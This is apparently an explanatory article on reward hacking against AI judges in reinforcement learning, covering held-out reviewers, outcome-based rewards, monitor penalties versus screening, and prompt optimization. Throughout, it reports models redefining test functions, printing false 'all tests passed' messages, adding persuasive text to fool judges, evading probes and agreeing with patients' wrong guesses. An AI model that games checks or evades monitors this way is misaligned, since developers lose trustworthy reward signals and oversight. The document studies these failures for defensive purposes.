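After their training run collapsed into producing opening lines, Zhao and colleagues taught new judges to reject such lines. They labeled the first sentences of 20,000 GPT-4o-mini answers as wrong and trained the judges on these fragments together with 160,000 graded examples. The fragments included none of the ten nearly empty responses used in the test.

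| Judge | Average false approval rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, from the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and the fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement in the 7B model came from ordinary training as a judge, although the trained judges also used different prompts. The fragments removed most of the remaining errors with little harm to normal grading. Agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without them. With the fragments, accuracy was half a point lower on one standard test and about two points higher on its harder version.

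Training a judge only for accuracy can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned judge with the model it was built from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone bracket as correct on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. Models trained on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

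The rates in the table come from a fixed list of responses. Zhao and colleagues note that their fragments cover the openings of solutions, and that phrases typical of endings, such as claims to have checked the work, need further study. Self-praise often appears in endings. A developer could therefore repeat the process during training by sampling the current executor, finding bad outputs that the judge accepts, and adding them to the judge's training set. Examples with the highest exposure would be the most urgent.

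### A reviewer kept out of training

A developer can have a second reviewer score some of the executor's outputs without using those scores as rewards. If the executor is improving, both reviewers should approve more of its work. If it is exploiting the training judge, the gap between the two approval rates should grow. Here is an invented example:

| Training step | Training judge approves | Held-out reviewer approves | Gap in points |
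|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| 100 | 52% | 47% | 5 |
| 200 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| 300 | 76% | 45% | 31 |

The initial gap of four points may only mean that the held-out reviewer is stricter. Over the first 100 steps, both rates rise by similar amounts. Over the next 100, the training judge's rate rises by 12 points and the held-out reviewer's by only three. A developer with only the training judge's verdicts would see the same 12-point gain each time, even if the work were getting worse.

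If each check covers 400 outputs and the reviewers disagree on about a fifth of them, chance could change the gap between checks by about six points either way. The rise from 5 to 14 points is larger than that, so it is a real warning. The developer should read outputs the reviewers disagree on, since the held-out reviewer could be the one making mistakes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an executor trained on medical questions and evaluated by three frontier models. At each check, the researchers measured the share of rubric criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three evaluators rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate medical benchmark, the score of the executor trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost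 a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop at step 200.

A held-out reviewer gradually loses its independence if developers keep using its scores to choose between versions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends keeping a final test set untouched for this reason. Wahi also distinguishes new test questions from new evaluators. New questions can show that an executor has memorized answers, but they don't fix the judge's weaknesses.

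### Rewards that wording cannot change

Persuasive text can't influence a reward based only on a result. In a control experiment, Wang replaced the AI judge with a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The larger model's accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points, while training with AI judges had produced no detectable gain. The smaller model did not detectably improve with either kind of reward, so an accurate reward does not guarantee learning.

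*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) includes a similar comparison over a longer run. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards from a fine-tuned AI judge diverged sharply from GPT-4o's separate assessment, while those from a rule-based checker stayed close to it.

For code, a developer can base the reward on tests that the executor cannot edit, with results taken directly from the test machine. Tests cover only some of what makes code good, so the developer may still want a judge for readability or design. Using the judge's score as the reward only when the tests pass, and giving 0 otherwise, would keep the judge from rewarding code that fails. Wording that sways the judge could still raise the reward for code that passes, including code with a flaw that the tests miss.

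*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that rewards based only on outcomes saturated within a few steps, leaving little difference between attempts for training to learn from. Harder tasks would restore those differences, but they may also make exploitation more likely.

### Penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B

Sometimes the outcome check itself has a loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three environments in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to cheat without being prompted to. In the main one, the model solves programming problems and earns 3 points for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles. The loophole is that its solution can redefine the function that runs the tests. Without countermeasures, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs.

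The researchers then added a monitor to detect cheating. One kind was an AI judge that read the solution, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They used the monitor's verdict in two ways:

- A penalty subtracts points from a flagged solution, so training pushes the model away from similar ones.
- Screening removes a flagged solution from the training batch, so the model learns nothing from it.

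Simple penalties failed in most runs. With Qwen3 235B as the monitoring judge, the trained model solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than before training and far less than a model trained without the loophole. A more capable judge, GLM 5.1, raised this to 19.4%. With the probe, the model solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

Screening with the probe kept the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid detection, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge worked no better than a penalty. In earlier experiments on the same loophole, with three runs per setting, screening reduced coding performance by about two percentage points less than penalties did when the monitors were equally accurate. But a little cheating developed even when screening used perfect labels, apparently because the model kept redefining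 the test function in solutions that also worked, which screening did not discourage.

The model also learned to add text aimed at the judge. Among solutions that cheated in monitored runs, 29% had an explanation after the code and 21% printed labeled test cases, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs. Some solutions printed a message that all tests had passed. Nobody asked for these additions, which closely resemble the persuasive framing in pull requests. But each was only very weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so no single addition explains how the model got past the judge.

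The model first cheated in ways that the probe already detected poorly. Later, once cheating was common, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe detected less. A developer who looked only at the final model would not see which change came first.

The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, the monitoring judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and that of three other judges fell by 30 to 34. The exact figures are uncertain with so few runs, but a held-out reviewer in such a case would also lose much of its accuracy, so the gap between the two reviewers' scores would understate the problem.

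### When a penalty favors what the detector misses

A monitor with random errors is harder to exploit than one with predictable errors. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time but made their mistakes at random. The simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

A cheating solution earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. With a 90% chance of detection, cheating earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average if the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of its attempts. Honest attempts earn more as long as the monitor misses fewer than a quarter of the cheats. If the misses follow a pattern, the model can learn it and push the miss rate above a quarter.

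The same thing can happen with injections. Suppose that a judge approves 5% of ordinary bad outputs and 30% of those with an injection, which may be obvious or subtle. A detector then rejects 90% of the obvious injections and 20% of the subtle ones. If each round of training copies the approved outputs, as in the selection rule, the shares among bad outputs change as follows:

| Rounds | Obvious, no detector | Subtle, no detector | Obvious, with detector | Subtle, with detector |
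|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 78% | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 72% |

At first, the detector greatly slows the spread of injections. After three rounds, about 10% of bad outputs contain one, compared with 82% without the detector. But it also helps subtle injections spread. Over those three rounds, injections become five times as common, while the alarm rate rises only from 1.8% to 2.4% of bad outputs. To make every kind of injection decline, the detector would have to catch more than 83% of each kind, which good average performance does not guarantee.

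A larger penalty does not solve the problem. Wong and colleagues found that weak penalties failed to stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed more of it but were more likely to teach the model to evade the probe. At the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

Changing the problems may be safer because it doesn't give the model a detector to evade. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and the cheating began about 70 steps later. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that gets accepted competes with few successful attempts. A developer could start with problems that the executor can often solve and make them harder as it improves, though they must stay hard enough for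 it to learn from them.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other environments, using easier problems, more sensitive monitors and a stronger judge. In medical chat, the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses. The combined approach reduced this behavior to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In biography writing, the judge stopped the model from scoring points with invented facts, but a probe with screening reduced cheating by only nine percentage points. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might evade the monitors in more sophisticated ways.

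### Strategies written as readable instructions

GEPA is a search program that improves an executor's instructions instead of its weights. It has a language model rewrite the instructions in response to scores. Biddulph and Carroll used it in settings with flawed rewards and found that the resulting instructions described the cheating strategies in readable language. Removing those descriptions reduced the cheating.

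In one setting, the executor built chains of words and then criticised its own work for an AI grader. Admitting a flaw could lower the score, so the reward favored confident claims that everything was correct. Trained weights can store such a habit without any written trace, but GEPA has to put it into the instructions, where a person can find and delete it. But in an early version of this setting, the executor often left out the self-criticism even before any optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add that habit to the instructions.

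Readable instructions can also have effects a reader would not expect. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

Attackers can also target the optimizer. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), fake feedback inside user queries led an optimizer to write instructions that raised the success rate of harmful requests to a model by 23 percentage points. Marking the suspect text for the optimizer cut the increase to seven percentage points.

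GEPA's advantage largely disappears when a developer trains the weights, because good instructions do not prevent the model from learning other behavior. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested this on models rewarded for changing another model's beliefs. Before training, written guidance on acceptable strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% and 13.8% in two models, but the benefit did not last once training rewarded persuasion alone.

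A developer can still use GEPA to find loopholes by running it against the judge, reading the instructions it produces, and repairing the judge before training any weights. Biddulph and Carroll also showed GEPA examples from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, which helped it put some of that model's strategies into words. In two of their three settings, though, no set of instructions matched the reward that weight training achieved. Instructions that contain no exploits are therefore weak evidence that the weights have learned nothing worse.

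### Should the training judge also approve the work?

Using one reviewer both in training and for later review teaches the executor the standard its work will have to meet, and leaves the developer with only one reviewer to maintain. If the developer can afford only one strong model, it is useful in both roles. Within each model family that Wang tested, training fooled the larger judge less deeply, and Wong and colleagues likewise recommend more capable judges for training. A separate reviewer may add less protection than it seems to, because it can share the training judge's weaknesses.

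The argument for separation is that training makes the judge's approval less informative. In Wang's most extreme case, the judge came to accept all of the model's answers to test problems, although only 2% were correct, so as the final check it would have caught none of the wrong ones. Wahi argues for separating an AI's judgment from the decision to accept a change, and describes a system in which mechanical checks can reject a prompt change that an AI reviewer has approved.

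The evidence favors separation, but a second model that reads the same text may recover only part of the lost protection. In the runs Wong and colleagues checked, the judges kept out of training lost 9 to 13 percentage points less accuracy than the monitoring judge, which is useful but far from full independence. A final reviewer that can run the code, or see records the executor cannot write, is more likely to catch what the training judge missed.

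Separation also requires controlling later training data. If a company trains its next executor on pull requests that the final reviewer approved, that reviewer is also a training judge, even if nobody uses its verdicts as numerical rewards.
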